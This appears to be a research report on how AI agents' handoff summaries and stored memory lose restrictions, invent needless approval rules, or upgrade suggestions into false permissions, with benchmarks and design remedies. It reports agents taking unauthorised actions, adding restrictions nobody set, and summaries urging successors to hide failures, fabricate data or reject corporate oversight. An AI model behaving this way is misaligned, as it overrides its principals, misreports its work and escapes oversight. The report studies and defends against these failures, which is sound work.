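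The tests used small open-weight models that had to summarise their own work and continue from the summary. On tasks Chu had set aside for testing, 1.2% of summaries from Qwen3-8B and 2.4% from gpt-oss-20b stated a restriction that did not exist. False authorisations were rarer, at 0.1% and 1.3%, or 1 and 14 summaries out of more than a thousand for each model. These are minimum rates, because two AI readers had to confirm each case and they read only the summaries that a simple rule-based filter had flagged. When Chu labelled 60 items by hand, 12 that the AI readers had not confirmed also looked unsupported.

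Most of the false authorisations had an identifiable source. Of 42 that Chu traced in the held-out tasks, 18 followed an approval that the agent had seen someone withdraw. Another 21 followed a remark from someone with no power to approve anything, such as "cron tweaks don't need approval" (a cron job is a task that a computer runs on a schedule). In these cases the summary recorded a colleague's opinion as permission, much as the planning agent in the records example turned an option into a step.

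A false sentence followed by a bad action does not prove that the sentence caused the action, since the next agent might have done the same without it. Chu dealt with this through *same-snapshot replay*, which works as follows:

1. Restore the environment to its exact state when the agent wrote the summary.
2. Run the successor four times with the original summary.
3. Run it four more times with the suspect sentence replaced by harmless filler of about the same length.
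4. As a control, run it with a different sentence changed and the suspect one left in.

If behaviour changes in the third step but not in the fourth, the suspect sentence was probably the cause.

For invented restrictions, the method's strong early result did not hold up on other tasks. On the tasks Chu used for development, removing the sentence cut needless requests for approval from 251 to 151 of 256 runs. In a test Chu planned in advance on held-out tasks, these requests fell only from 126 to 119 of 148 runs (p = 0.58, so chance alone would often produce a difference that large). A follow-up on new tasks gave p = 0.027, but that result depended on a few templates, and a further planned check gave p = 0.11.

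The null result has a plausible explanation. In many held-out cases, the agent had asked to publish to the wrong place, been refused, and then written that publishing needed approval. Deleting that sentence did not tell the successor where it could publish, so it often asked about the wrong place again. When Chu wrote the true permission into the summary instead, the number of runs with a request fell to 43 of 148.

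False authorisations are more dangerous, and the evidence that they change behaviour is somewhat better. Removing them cut unauthorised actions from 24 to 7 of 120 runs in two sets that Chu combined after seeing the data, and from 17 to 11 of 48 in a later set. Successors with the full history took 0 such actions in the combined sets and 4 in the later one. Removing false authorisations reduced unauthorised actions each time, but there were too few cases to estimate the size of the effect reliably.

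The paper's best-supported result comes from changing one line of the agents' instructions. Chu replaced "Some actions need approval" with a sentence saying that an action needs approval only if the rules or the user's request explicitly require it. The share of summaries with invented restrictions fell from 5.0% to 1.8% on the development tasks and from 1.8% to 0.3% on the held-out ones, both in tests fixed beforehand. The agents asked for the approvals they needed about as often as before, in 2,199 of 3,840 runs compared with 2,205. The change suits a company whose rules are complete, but where some requirements are unwritten, it could stop an agent from asking a question it should ask. It had no measurable effect on unauthorised actions.

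OpenAI has reported stranger inventions from its own training runs. In one that Willison reproduces, a model adding a feature to a web service summarised its work for its successor and included instructions to the effect that the successor was free from "the roles and identities that bind other chatbots" and did not answer to corporations or governments. The successor continued programming without mentioning these instructions, and a later summary omitted them. OpenAI saw no change in behaviour and said that it observed such instructions extremely rarely.

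Two other findings from OpenAI, which Chu summarises, bear more directly on unapproved changes. In one case the successor did follow task restrictions that its predecessor had made up. In a separate report, OpenAI describes summaries that contained instructions to hide failures or to invent missing data without saying so. It flagged these in 2.15% of one model's compaction summaries and 0.27% of another's during reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from scores on its attempts. Better grading lowered the rate in later runs. The percentages don't show how often successors obeyed the instructions. Still, the successor reads such a summary as its own notes, and often no person reads it.

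### What happens over several handoffs

Suppose a restriction survives each handoff with probability 0.95. If the losses are independent, it survives *n* handoffs with probability 0.95ⁿ, and five with probability

0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77.

If each summary keeps a restriction 19 times out of 20, nearly one restriction in four is lost after five handoffs. The loss depends heavily on how reliable each handoff is. In the pipeline that Li and Wang tested, facts survived two handoffs in 7 of 16 cases with one model and 29 of 30 with the other, or about 66% and 98% per handoff. At those rates, about 13% and 92% of facts would survive five handoffs.

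Losses at different handoffs are probably not independent, partly because some restrictions are more robust than others. Suppose half of them always survive and the other half survive each handoff with probability 0.90. The average survival rate at the first handoff is still 0.95, but the share left after five is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.90⁵ ≈ 0.80, because the fragile restrictions disappear early and the rest are safe. Xu and colleagues found something like this in their teams with three levels of supervisors, where 71.9% of losses happened at the first handoff. With equal and independent risks at three handoffs, the first would account for only about 35%. In a system like theirs, the simple formula overstates the danger of adding more handoffs.

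Loss can grow over several handoffs because a restriction that one summary has weakened is easier for the next to drop. For example, "must not" can become "should not yet", and then a note in a list. Wang and colleagues tested chains of three handoffs. When agents passed on the whole previous handoff, the extra loss after the first step was too small to distinguish from zero. When they recalled only parts of it, the average score for limiting phrases fell by a further 0.38 with GPT-5-mini and 0.28 with DeepSeek-R1-32B.

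Whether later writers can see the original may matter most. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, Liu (2026) had chains of eight agents play small text games with hidden rules, each agent inheriting a note of at most 300 characters. Most of the loss came from summarising earlier summaries. On the games where the chain had lost the most, notes of the same length recovered 70% to 82% of that loss when each writer could also read the full record of the earlier games. In the calculation, if the fifth summary comes from the original record, the first four no longer matter and the restriction survives with probability 0.95 instead of 0.77. The gain may differ in a company, because Liu's agents had to work out their rules, whereas a company usually states its restrictions.

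Without the original, a later agent is unlikely to repair the damage. Wang and colleagues removed the limits from sensitive facts and examined 40 of the handoffs that agents then wrote. Only three added language restricting the facts.

### Do small models and artificial tasks exaggerate the problem?

There are good reasons to think these experiments overstate the problem. Li and Wang's better model lost few facts. In the experiments of Sun and colleagues, GPT-5.4 without its reasoning mode deactivated 2.9% of blockers across all conditions, while DeepSeek V4 Pro deactivated 65% to 70%. Chu found invented restrictions in only 3 of 1,130 summaries by Kimi K2.6, a trillion-parameter model, and no false authorisations. Some of the tasks were also harsh, since few companies limit a handoff to 25 words or tell an executor that caveats are no reason to stop.

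But neither size nor reasoning reliably prevents these errors. GPT-5.4 deactivated 17.6% of blockers with reasoning on, six times as many as with it off. Two other large models in Chu's tests, with 117 and 235 billion parameters, invented restrictions about as often as the small ones. Liu found a loss in all six models tested, including gpt-6.1-sol, a recent OpenAI model. The stronger models lost little on games that were easy for them and more on games at the edge of their ability.

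Artificial tasks can also make the problem look milder than it is. Most of these experiments use a short history with one or two clearly stated restrictions, but a week of work by a team of agents might involve dozens of restrictions, some of them contradictory. Wang and colleagues repeated their measurement on 493 examples from an earlier privacy dataset written by other researchers. Under compression, limiting phrases scored 0.28 on these examples, well below the scores on the team's own scenarios.

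The evidence hardest to reconcile with the objection comes from Xu and colleagues, who combined a strong model with a weak one. The strong model was GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading OpenAI model in mid-2026, and the weak one was the small, cheap GPT-5.4 Nano. The figures are averages over the four arrangements with supervisors.

| Lead agent | Executors | Restriction lost or weakened | Reserved action carried out |
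|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.5% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.4 Nano | 50.9% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | GPT-5.4 Nano | 1.7% | 9.4% |

Sol, the stronger model, was far worse than Nano at passing on restrictions, according to the one model that judged the handoffs. Sol was still safe when it led other Sols, because they held back even when the handoff left out a restriction. Nano executors lacked that restraint, and they took unauthorised actions more than twice as often when Sol led them as when another Nano did. Companies have the most reason to choose a strong lead with cheap executors, because it keeps down the cost of a large team.

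## How stored memory turns reports and suggestions into permissions

A handoff summary usually serves one agent, soon after its predecessor wrote it. Many agents also have *persistent memory*, a store of short notes that they can use in tasks weeks later. A language model fills the store by reading a long run of messages and writing down what seems worth keeping, a step known as *consolidation*. The messages come from users, tools, web pages and the agent itself, but the notes are mostly plain statements. An agent that retrieves a note can't see the original messages.

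In the records example, suppose a memory writer reads the research agent's option alongside a supplier's guide that recommends deleting old records. The memory writer might store "The company deletes customer records after 24 months." Six months later, someone asks another agent to tidy up the database, and that agent finds what looks like a company rule.

### The same claim from different sources

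AuthMem-Bench, which Zhan and colleagues published in August 2026, tests for this with pairs of conversations that differ only in who made a claim. In one pair, a customer asks an airline's agent about cancelling a reservation. In the first version, the customer adds, "My home city is Asterhaven." In the second, the claim appears only in a third party's report, included in the result of the agent's policy lookup. A memory writer can store both as "The user's home city is Asterhaven." When a later task needs the home city, the agent should use the stored value only if the customer supplied it.

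The benchmark combines each of 50 customer-service conversations with each of seven such changes, making 350 pairs. The table covers the versions in which the source did not permit the later use. A claim counts as upgraded if the memory left out the limit that came with its source.

| What the source supplied | What it must not become | Kept in memory | Upgraded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third party's report about the user | Fact about the user | 54.6% | 39.1% |
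| Outside procedure | Standing rule | 40.0% | 34.2% |
| Claim that nobody endorsed | Operational fact | 21.3% | 16.6% |
| Mixed evidence from user and tool | Unqualified fact or rule | 19.3% | 16.0% |
| Assistant's suggestion | User's decision | 27.4% | 13.0% |
| Outside suggestion | User's preference | 15.8% | 3.3% |
| Tool's observation | User's intention | 3.4% | 2.4% |

This happened especially often with outside procedures. When a writer kept one, it recorded the procedure as a standing rule about 86% of the time. Writers were much better at keeping outside suggestions separate from the user's own preferences.

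### Why forgetting can look like safety

Zhan and colleagues tested seven models with seven consolidation prompts, five of them adapted from existing memory products. Upgrades, in which a claim was stored without its limits, occurred in 48 of the 49 combinations. One upgrade in 350 cases was enough for a combination to count, so the average rate of 17.8% is more informative. The models stored another 8.2% of the claims with their limits intact and omitted the remaining 74.0%, so about two thirds of the claims that reached memory had lost their limits.

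The only combination without upgrades, GPT-5.5 with a prompt based on the product Mem0, had stored none of the 350 claims. To test how often claims would be upgraded if they weren't forgotten, the researchers marked each claim and required the writer to store it. With a minimal prompt, GPT-5.5's upgrade rate rose from 6.9% of claims to 44.9%. A company that compares memory systems only by their upgrade rates could therefore choose the one that stores the fewest claims.

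Telling writers to record who said what, and whether the user agreed, cut the average rate at which they upgraded marked claims from 55.8% to 9.9%. The result varied widely by model. Under this instruction, Gemini 3.1 Pro upgraded 0.6% of claims, while GPT-5.4 mini upgraded 29.7%.

### What agents do when the source is missing

In a separate test, Zhan and colleagues gave agents the stored note directly, so forgetting could not affect the results. The table shows how often seven models took the action that depended on the note.

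| What the agent received | Action taken without permission | Action taken with permission |
|---|---|---|
| Claim alone | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| Claim alone, with a general warning about memory | 26.2% | 26.1% |
| Claim with its source in the sentence | 40.5% | 53.6% |
| Claim alone, with a correct authority label | 5.8% | 53.9% |
| Claim with its source and a correct label | 2.7% | 53.9% |

When the note contained only the claim, agents acted about equally often with and without permission, because nothing in the note distinguished the two cases. Adding a general warning halved both rates but didn't help agents tell the cases apart. Only the labels sharply reduced unauthorised actions without affecting authorised ones.

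*Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) found a related weakness in agents that decide whether to grant computer access. When the memory falsely stated that Alice's clearance was "admin", all five models wrongly granted 81% of requests. Changing the memory to "Alice is probably an admin" cut that to between 0% and 40%. But most models treated claims marked "reportedly" as fact, which may help explain why naming the source in the sentence did so little in AuthMem-Bench.

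The memory products mem0 and LangMem stored every tentative remark in Kwon's main test as a definite fact. This can cause harm even when nobody plants a false remark. In some sessions, Alice had been an administrator but lost the role in a conversation that the memory writer never received. An agent using the stored notes then granted 69% of requests with mem0 and 75% with LangMem, though each figure comes from only 16 requests.

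Adding an "unverified" tag to the memory had no effect on two of Kwon's five models in the access task. Labels did work in AuthMem-Bench, but they came with a rule about what each one permitted, and trusted notes carried a different label from untrusted ones. Kwon's tag had no such rule. When Kwon instead told agents to distrust the memory, they referred every request to someone else, even when the memory was correct. The three models tested with access to a reliable staff directory decided every request correctly.

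### Storing the source with the memory

Zhan and colleagues supplied the correct labels in AuthMem-Bench themselves, so they also built a system that assigned its own labels. For each note, a model identified the message that best supported it. Ordinary code then converted the sender's role into a label, and the system stored it with the note.

The agent took an unauthorised action in 59 of 350 cases (16.9%) without labels and in none with them, while legitimate actions went from 139 to 140 of 350. On the 70 pairs set aside for testing, unauthorised actions fell from 10 to zero. Because the cases all derive from 50 conversations, the true rate of unauthorised actions with labels could be as high as about 7%.

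The starting rate was well below 50.3% mainly because the writer had stored only 139 of the 350 claims. Labels also can't restore information the writer didn't store, which is one reason the rate of legitimate actions stayed at 40%.

Under the labelling rule, a user's message can authorise an action, but a message from the assistant or a tool cannot. When agents work in a chain, however, the text in the user's position may come from another agent. A label based on position alone would then mark a planning agent's request as a person's decision, so the system needs to record who wrote the text.

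### When permissions change over time

Claims in AuthMem-Bench have a fixed status, but real permissions can expire, and approvers can narrow or withdraw them. EAL-Bench (Cerruti and colleagues, September 2026) covers such changes in 36 invented cases from procurement, cybersecurity and finance. A writer turns a long office history into memory, and an executor that sees only this memory decides a new request. The correct answer comes from a hidden ledger that code calculates from the valid approvals. Both executors had earlier decided every request correctly when given accurate memories, so they were unlikely to be the source of later errors.

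The benchmark separates when false authority forms from when an executor acts on it. In the lunch-ordering case described earlier, it forms when the writer copies reception refreshments from the purchasing software into a permission that covers only lunches. The executor acts on it by placing a $6,000 order for refreshments, which is permitted in the memory but not in the ledger. The benchmark also includes a request for $6,000 of lunches, identical in every other field, which the executor should approve, so an executor that refused everything would score badly.

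Let *F* be the event that the memory permits an action which the ledger does not, and *G* the event that the executor takes that action. Among unauthorised requests,

P(*F* and *G*) = P(*F*) × P(*G* | *F*).

With typed memory updated in steps, the probability that a memory contained false authority, P(*F*), was 10.5% in cybersecurity, 25.9% in procurement and 45.4% in finance. To measure how often the executor acted on such memories, P(*G* | *F*), Cerruti and colleagues ran 390 trials with memories that contained false authority. The executor took the unauthorised action in 99.0% of them. When they replaced each memory with a correct one and changed nothing else, it did so in 1 of 390 trials.

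The error was therefore almost entirely in the memory. Replacing one executor with the other changed the unauthorised rate by less than one percentage point in each domain. Strong executors can hold back when a handoff omits a restriction, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in the delegation experiments described earlier. A false permission is probably harder to resist because it gives the executor a reason to act, but Cerruti and colleagues did not test Sol.

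### Why typed memory did both best and worst

*Typed memory* stores each permission as a record with fixed fields, such as vendor, category, maximum amount and expiry date. It seems a natural way to keep permissions from becoming vague. Cerruti and colleagues compared it with free text. They also compared writing the memory once from the full history with updating it in steps. The figures are averages over the three domains.

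| Memory | Unauthorised requests carried out | Legitimate requests carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Typed, written once | 0.8% | 95.9% |
| Free text, written once | 1.3% | 97.4% |
| Free text, updated in steps | 14.9% | 90.2% |
| Typed, updated in steps | 27.7% | 94.5% |

A writer with the full history can compare the approver's decision with the later entry in the purchasing software, but one that works in steps sees only its existing memory and the newest messages. This gives it little information for correcting an earlier error. In one procurement test, a wrong memory was still wrong after the next update 97% to 98% of the time.

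Structured fields do not prevent this. In one case, the approver had allowed a buyer to spend up to $9,500 on computing and storage, but the typed record gave a limit of $18,000 and added managed support. The record cited three source messages, as the format required, but none was an approval. Two came from purchasing systems and reported that a migration had imported the old $18,000 figure. Software can easily check that a limit is a number and that a cited message exists, but neither check shows that an approver set the limit.

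It is less clear why typed memory did worse than free text when writers updated it in steps. The size limit may explain part of the gap, since the software discarded about half of the free-text updates for exceeding it. These discards also help explain why free text allowed fewer legitimate actions. Typed records at least let code compare each permission with the ledger, which is how the researchers traced the errors.

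In procurement and finance, most errors began when someone without authority repeated an old permission. The researchers confirmed this with generated procurement histories that differed only in such repetitions. False authority formed for 0.5% of unauthorised requests with no repetitions, 17.5% with two and 13.4% with four. In most cybersecurity errors, the writer tried to record a genuine change, but the software rejected its update as malformed or too long and kept the old permission.

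Agents' own activity logs can also create false permissions. In one run, an executor correctly referred a $5,700 coffee order to an approver instead of placing it. The writer then turned the log line recording this referral into an active permission for that exact order. Across the experiment, writers created 171 permission records that cited only the agent's own log lines, compared with 4 when the added lines had no content about actions. The larger effect was on legitimate work, which fell by 14.3 percentage points relative to that control.

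### What the remedies cost

Cerruti and colleagues tried four main remedies on typed memory updated in steps. *Source filtering* deletes any permission that cites a message from someone who cannot grant permissions. With an *event log*, the writer only extracts what changed. Software then adds each change to a log that nobody can edit, and a fixed program, the *reducer*, calculates the current permissions. *Periodic rebuilding* discards the memory after every three blocks of messages and rewrites it from the full history. The *writer instruction* tells the model to record only permissions that an authorised approver has granted.

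Each cell gives the percentage of unauthorised requests carried out, then the percentage of legitimate ones. The last column weights all requests equally, so its starting rate is 23.5% rather than 27.7%, the average across domains.

| Remedy | Procurement | Cybersecurity | Finance | All requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 / 96.2 | 10.5 / 88.4 | 45.9 / 98.8 | 23.5 / 93.1 |
| Source filtering | 7.0 / 12.8 | 10.5 / 88.4 | 1.2 / 28.0 | 7.3 / 53.2 |
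| Event log | 9.2 / 92.1 | 11.6 / 77.5 | 4.9 / 24.4 | 9.3 / 68.6 |
| Periodic rebuilding | 5.6 / 96.6 | 6.6 / 92.7 | 0.7 / 98.8 | 4.9 / 95.2 |
| Writer instruction | 8.5 / 98.5 | 20.4 / 78.7 | 11.8 / 99.4 | 15.0 / 89.1 |

Source filtering blocked so much legitimate work because it deleted valid permissions that cited a colleague's message as well as the approver's. It had no effect in cybersecurity, where the stale permissions had come from an approver. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a fuller version that stores each memory's source, trust level and history of changes, and checks this information before risky actions. But Cerruti and colleagues point out that a check on origin can't detect a permission with the right source but the wrong scope or expiry date.

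The event log failed mostly because the writer left events out. If the writer missed a grant, the executor blocked legitimate work, and if it missed a withdrawal, the old permission stayed active. When the researchers supplied the correct events, the reducer reproduced the ledger exactly.

Other developers have built agents around such logs. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a system that recalculates an agent's whole state from its log, and *ESAA-Conversational* (2026) uses a log to pass work between coding agents and record who produced each event. Guo and Guo (2026) ran the best independent test, in *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering*. They gave models logs of access permissions being granted, withdrawn and restored. After 256 events, systems in which a model extracted the change from each line and code applied the rules answered 80% to 89% of questions correctly. When two of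 the models applied the same extracted changes themselves, they scored 58% and 59%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Extraction was easy in that test, where one model read 35,743 of 35,744 log lines correctly, while the writers in EAL-Bench missed nearly 3,000 changes buried in office messages. An event log therefore works better for a company whose approvals are short, standard entries than for one whose managers approve things in conversation.

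Rebuilding improved safety without reducing legitimate work overall, but the writer had to read 1.2 to 3.0 times as much text. In longer procurement cases, 2.5% of unauthorised requests went through when the writer rebuilt after the last misleading messages, compared with 48.1% when it rebuilt earlier and then made two ordinary updates. This comparison used one run per case, but the gap is large. Rebuilding when a consequential request arrives would avoid guessing the right moment.

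The writer instruction is the easiest remedy to apply, and it worked well where writers had believed the wrong people. In cybersecurity, it nearly doubled unauthorised actions because writers produced more updates that the software rejected. The researchers could not explain why. Doubling the memory's size limit worked much better in cybersecurity, cutting unauthorised actions from 12.5% to 1.6% in a test with four writers.

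A company could also give the executor the full history instead of stored memory. In Guo and Guo's test, GPT-OSS-120B answered 95% of questions correctly from a 256-event log, but at 1,024 events it scored about ten points lower than a calculated list of current permissions. Reading the full history was less dependable in EAL-Bench, where the same model was one of two executors. Together, they carried out 0% of unauthorised requests in procurement, 13.0% in finance and 33.6% in cybersecurity.

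Half the requests in EAL-Bench are unauthorised, which makes strict remedies look better than they would in most companies. Let *q* be the share of requests that are unauthorised, *C*ᵤ the cost of carrying one out and *C*ᵦ the cost of blocking a legitimate one. Source filtering cut unauthorised actions by 16.2 percentage points and legitimate ones by 39.9, so it is worthwhile compared with doing nothing only if

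0.162 *q* *C*ᵤ > 0.399 (1 − *q*) *C*ᵦ.

If 1% of requests are unauthorised, an unauthorised action must do about 240 times as much harm as blocking a legitimate one. For the event log, the figure is about 170. Deleting a customer database might do that much harm, but ordering the wrong refreshments would not.

### Choosing a remedy

These results suggest the following order of work for a company that stores permissions in an agent's memory:

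1. **Look for a better source.** If a reliable system already holds the current permissions, have the executor consult it and use memory only for background.
2. **Test the existing memory.** Take past histories for which the correct permissions are known, replay them, and find the first update at which the memory permits something it shouldn't. Include the agent's own logs, and count legitimate requests that fail as well as unauthorised ones that succeed.
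3. **Repair failed updates first.** If the software is rejecting genuine changes, raise the size limit or simplify the format. When an update still fails, suspend the permissions it might affect until someone has checked them.
4. **Try the writer instruction if writers believe the wrong people.** Test it on each kind of work separately, and remove it wherever rejected updates increase.
5. **Rebuild before consequential actions.** If the full history is short enough to reread, write a fresh memory from it when the request arrives.
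6. **Use an event log when the history is too long.** Have approvers record grants and withdrawals in a standard form, and measure how many the writer misses before relying on the result.
7. **Keep source filtering for actions where a mistake would be very costly.** Send the requests it blocks to a person who can approve them, since many will be legitimate.

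## Defining the categories and the changes allowed between them

The memory experiments suggest that labels work best with a rule about what each one permits, so a company has to decide what its categories mean before it attaches any. The design takes four steps:

1. List the uses that would matter if an agent made them by mistake, such as running a script on live data or writing to customers.
2. Put work products with the same permitted uses in the same category, whatever their titles or file types.
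3. Name each promotion the company wants to allow, the person who approves it and the evidence that person needs.
4. Refuse every other promotion.

### Four categories for the records example

The company with the old customer records cares about four uses: discussing an idea, writing a script for it, adding the script to the main version of the company's code, and running it on the live database. Each use has its own category, which also permits the uses in the rows above it. Other choices of approvers could also be reasonable.

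| Category | Permitted uses | Approver | Evidence the approver needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | Reading, comparing, costing, sending to the lawyer | Nobody | None |
| Plan | Writing a script and testing it on invented records | Data owner | The exact steps and the lawyer's written clearance |
| Commit | Adding the script to the main code and rehearsing it on a copy of the database | A reviewer who did not write the script | The approved plan, the script, its settings and the test results |
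| Release | Running the script once on one named database | Operations lead | The commit, the number of records it would delete, a backup that restores correctly, and proof that the legal clearance still holds |

A work product's category depends on what approval it has received, not on what it is called. The planning agent's list of steps is a draft until the data owner approves it, even if its heading is "Final plan". A script that the coding agent has saved on its own branch of the repository is also a draft, even though programmers call the saved version a commit.

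With *n* categories in order, there are *n*(*n* − 1) possible changes from one to another. Four categories give twelve.

| From | To draft | To plan | To commit | To release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Draft** | – | Data owner approves | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| **Plan** | Demotion | – | Reviewer approves | Forbidden |
| **Commit** | Demotion | Demotion | – | Operations lead approves |
| **Release** | Demotion | Demotion | Demotion | – |

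The table allows three promotions and forbids three skips. The other six changes are demotions. Skips are dangerous because each approver checks something different. The operations lead can tell whether the backup works but may not know what the lawyer decided, so if work jumped from draft to release, the legal question could go unchecked. Banning skips isn't enough, because in the original example the work moved up one step at a time and nobody approved any of the three steps.

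### Why a promotion should create a new record

Hospitals have needed these distinctions for much longer than developers of AI agents have. A doctor's suggestion of a blood test, a plan to do one and an order for one can be worded almost identically, but only the order authorises a laboratory to act. In FHIR, HL7's standard for exchanging health records, all three are *requests*, and each request has two separate fields.

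The *intent* field records how much authority a request has. HL7 (2026) defines a proposal as a suggestion from someone who "does not have an intention to ensure it occurs". A plan is "an intention to ensure something occurs without providing an authorization for others to act". An order is a demand and "authorization for action by the requestor".

The *status* field gives the request's current state, such as draft, active, on hold, revoked or completed, so an order can be a draft and a proposal can be active. The records company's "draft" category is closest to FHIR's proposal, not its draft status.

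HL7's *Pattern Request*, which sets out the structure these records share, specifies that intent cannot be changed. Under HL7's *Order Initiation*, a guide still in draft, software therefore may not turn a plan into an order by editing it. It has to create a new request and link it to the plan through the `basedOn` field. In the records example, the data owner's approval would create a plan based on the research agent's note, and the note would stay a draft.

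Under this rule, nobody can change the category of a record that other agents already rely on, so an agent that saved a reference to the note last month still finds a draft there. The company can also let only a few accounts create plans, which is easier than controlling changes to a single field in a record that many agents may edit. Because the old records remain, anyone can follow the links back from the release and find the step at which "pending legal review" disappeared.

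The rule's main drawback involves withdrawals, because an order and the requests based on it change status separately. HL7 gives the example of a laboratory order that someone suspends after the blood draw is complete. If the data owner revokes the deletion plan, the commit and the release stay active unless the company's software follows the links and revokes them too. The rule also creates more records, so an agent that searches for "delete customer records" may find a draft, a plan and a commit with much the same text. It then has to check the category to determine which one it may use.

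Immutable intent also leaves some openings that a company copying FHIR would need to close:

- **Status can change in place.** Someone can create an order as a draft and later switch the same record to active. That one edit produces an authorisation without a new record. The records company can avoid this by creating a release only after the operations lead approves it, so that no draft releases exist.
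- **Content can change too.** FHIR sets no rules about edits, and a server could let someone alter the quantity in a completed order. The company should freeze the content along with the category, for example by storing its hash in the approval record.
- **A link is not an approval.** According to HL7, authority passes from a request to the requests based on it. That makes sense when a laboratory order leads to an order to draw blood. But a proposal has no authority to pass on, so an order based on one needs authority from whoever requests it. FHIR allows that requester to be a device, and it would be a mistake for an agent to treat every `basedOn` link as proof that a person agreed.

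FHIR also separates authorisation from execution. Even when an order is active, someone normally has to signal that work should start by tagging the order as actionable, creating a task that points to it, or sending a message that implies that work should start. The operations lead could likewise approve the deletion script on Monday and have it run on Saturday night, when few customers are online.

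### What a compiler can check

If every promotion creates a new kind of object, ordinary programming tools can enforce part of the table. A compiler rejects a program that divides a number by a name, because the two have different types. *Typestate* extends this check to an object's condition. For example, a program may read a file only while the file is open.

*Mechanisms for Compile-Time Enforcement of Security* (Strom, 1983) described the idea as part of a programming language at IBM, and Strom and Shaula Yemini developed it in 1986. The compiler checks the order of operations on each variable along every path the program could take. Pointers make this difficult because they can give one object two names. A program could close a file under one name and try to read it under the other, and the compiler might not detect the error. Strom's language therefore took away programmers' direct control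 of pointers. The same problem arises when agents edit work products in place, but not when an object's category never changes.

For the records example, the functions might look like this in Python:

```python
def approve_plan(draft: Draft, ok: OwnerApproval) -> Plan: ...
def approve_commit(plan: Plan, script: Draft, ok: Review) -> Commit: ...
def approve_release(commit: Commit, ok: OpsApproval) -> Release: ...
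def deploy(release: Release) -> None: ...
```

deploy(my_draft)   # a type checker rejects this line
```

Each line gives a function's inputs and, after the arrow, its output. `deploy` accepts only a release. Only `approve_release` produces a release, and it requires a commit, which in turn requires a plan. The three skips need no separate rules because no function performs them.

A type checker can therefore confirm, before the program runs, that no path through it deploys a draft. This holds only if the rest of the program cannot construct a `Release` directly and only `deploy` has the password to the live database. The checker also can't verify that the data owner read the plan before approving it.

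*Session types* do a similar job for programs that exchange messages. A session type lists which messages may pass between two programs, and in what order. Honda, Yoshida and Carbone, in *Multiparty asynchronous session types*, extended the idea to any number of participants by describing the whole conversation as one global type. Here is a simplified one for the first promotion:

```text
planner -> owner : Draft
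owner   -> coder : approve(Plan) or reject
```

*Asynchronous Global Protocols, Precisely* (Pischke, Masters and Yoshida, 2025) explains how developers use such a description. Developers derive a local type for each participant from the global type, then check each participant's program against its local type. In this example, the coder's local type requires it to wait for the owner's answer, and the planner's requires it to send a draft to the owner and stop. A planner program that sent its draft straight to the coder would fail the check, even if the coder's program would accept the draft.

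Neither method covers free text. A compiler treats "Should we delete old records?" and "Approved: delete old records" as strings, so a program may pass either one wherever it expects a string. A language model also chooses its actions while the program is running, after the compiler has finished. If the release agent can type commands into a general-purpose terminal, it can run the script without calling `deploy`.

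The guarantee therefore covers only the ordinary code around the models. To make use of it, the company should have agents pass `deploy` the identifier of a stored record, not a script or a description of one. The code can then look up the record at run time and refuse anything that isn't a release, though no compiler can do this check in advance.

### Categories in the Agent2Agent protocol

A company can add any categories it likes to its own software, but agents from different companies need a shared format. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) is an open standard for delegating work between agents. Google published it in April 2025, version 1.0 became final in March 2026, and more than 150 organisations support it, according to Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*. In A2A, the unit of work is a *task* and its outputs are *artifacts*, which are close to work products in this report's sense.

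A task has one of nine states:

| Group | States |
|---|---|
| Active | Submitted, working |
| Waiting | Input required, authorisation required |
| Finished | Completed, failed, cancelled, rejected |
| Unknown | Unspecified |

All nine task statuses describe the progress of a job. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a field-by-field reference, defines "completed" as having finished successfully. An agent that successfully drafts a deletion script therefore returns a completed task containing a draft, and an executor would be wrong to take "completed" to mean "approved".

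The "authorisation required" state, which an agent uses to pause when it needs a credential or a person's agreement, comes closest to an approval step. Ghumare explains that entering the state authorises nothing by itself, and that a credential given during one pause does not automatically cover later messages in the same task. The state applies to work inside a task, and the protocol has no equivalent for what happens to the output afterwards.

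In the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, an artifact has an identifier, a name, a description, its content, free-form metadata and a list of extensions. None of these fields specifies what a recipient may use the artifact for. Each message has a role, either "user" or "agent", but "user" means only that the message came from the client. The client can be another agent, so the "user" role is not evidence that a person wrote the message.

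A2A shares part of FHIR's approach to new versions. A finished task cannot restart, and any refinement has to be a new task. However, A2A's *Life of a Task* leaves it to the client to link old and new artifacts, and recommends that a refined artifact keep the original's name. In its example, a picture of a sailboat and a later red version are both named `sailboat_image.png` but have different identifiers. If someone approved `delete_records.sql` by name, the approval could therefore cover a later version that nobody has reviewed.

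An artifact's identifier only has to be unique within its task, and an agent can append content to an artifact it has already sent. An approval should therefore name the task and the artifact, include a hash of the content, and be issued only after the task has finished.

Developers can add a category through an *extension*, an agreed addition to the protocol. If an agent marks an extension as required, clients must understand and follow it. According to Aion, a software vendor, extensions can also add new states to the task's life cycle. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*, engineers at the data company Eon describe an extension the company wrote to carry more information about where answers came from. They also wanted a standard place to record who is asking, which any approval scheme would need.

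An extension would let a message state an artifact's category, but the recipient could not rely on that label alone. The agent that produces an artifact also fills in its metadata, so it could label its own draft a release. A2A's signatures cover the card on which an agent describes itself, not its artifacts, so a recipient would still have to look for a matching approval record.

### How many categories to have

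Every added category brings more rules to write and test. Ten ordered categories would have 90 possible changes between them: nine single-step promotions, 36 skips and 45 demotions. A new category is worth having only if it permits a different set of uses and some person or program will treat it differently. "Commit" and "release" meet this standard because the company wants code in its repository that nobody may yet run on customer data, but "draft" and "polished draft" do not.

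FHIR adds detail without adding top-level categories by defining narrower kinds within a category. One kind of "order", for example, is an instance order, which authorises a single occurrence, such as one dose of a drug. Software that handles only the broad category can treat it as an ordinary order. HL7 allows a record to change from a broad intent to a narrower kind of the same intent, because the change only refines the intent. A company that copies this approach should check that the narrower kind never permits a use that the broader one forbids.

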